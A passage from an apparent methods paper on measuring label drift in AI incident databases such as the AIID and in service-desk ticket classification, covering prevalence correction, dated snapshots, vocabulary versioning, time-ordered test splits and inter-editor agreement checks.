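For the old fraud classifier, the observed share is 7.8%, so the true share is (0.078 − 0.02) / (0.60 − 0.02), or 10%. For the new one, the true share is (0.135 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), also 10%. But a sample of 100 incidents would contain only about ten fraud cases, too few to reliably distinguish an s of 90% from one of 70%, so rare categories need a larger sample.

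Researchers have already relabelled samples of AI incidents to test how well a language model labelled them. *A pragmatic classification framework* gave its raters shuffled incidents without the model's answers, and Allmendinger and colleagues had a person check 100 incidents. Neither study compared an old vocabulary with a new one. Service desks have less need for such samples because they get a label with every closed ticket.

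Dated snapshots are already common practice for AI incidents. The AIID offers them for download, so others can repeat an analysis on the same data. Comparing two snapshots can also separate new events from new labels. Suppose 40 incidents are labelled "privacy" in one snapshot and 70 in a later one. If 52 of the 70 were already in the database at the first snapshot, relabelling accounts for a net increase of 12 and new records for the other 18. Some of those 18 may be old events that editors added late, so a researcher should check the incident dates too.

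The AIID has also begun to version its vocabulary. The guide has a version number and a date, and the ID of a merged entity redirects to the entry that replaced it. The redirect works like the table that converts "desktop support" to "workplace services". Storing the version next to each label would also help, because a researcher could then tell whether an editor had decided against "AI coding assistants" or the label had not been available. On service desks, Mandal and colleagues' hand-written rules for reorganised groups serve a similar purpose.

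Testing on later data is well established for tickets and bug reports but not for AI incidents, where Russo and colleagues ordered only their training reports by date. Researchers could train a model on incidents up to the end of 2024 and test it on those from 2025 and 2026, scoring each quarter separately. To find the cause of any decline, they could score the later incidents twice, once against the editors' labels and once against labels assigned under the 2024 rules. If accuracy fell only with the editors' labels, changes in the label vocabulary would be the likely cause, but if it fell with both, the incidents themselves had probably changed.

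Alarms for falling accuracy, like Softtech's, have so far been used for tickets. An incident database couldn't simply copy them, because no team sends back a mislabeled record, and the error may go unnoticed for years. The AIID could instead have a second editor label a few random incidents each month without seeing the first editor's labels. A drop in agreement would show that a definition had become unclear or that a new kind of incident didn't fit the existing labels, though it wouldn't show which editor was right.
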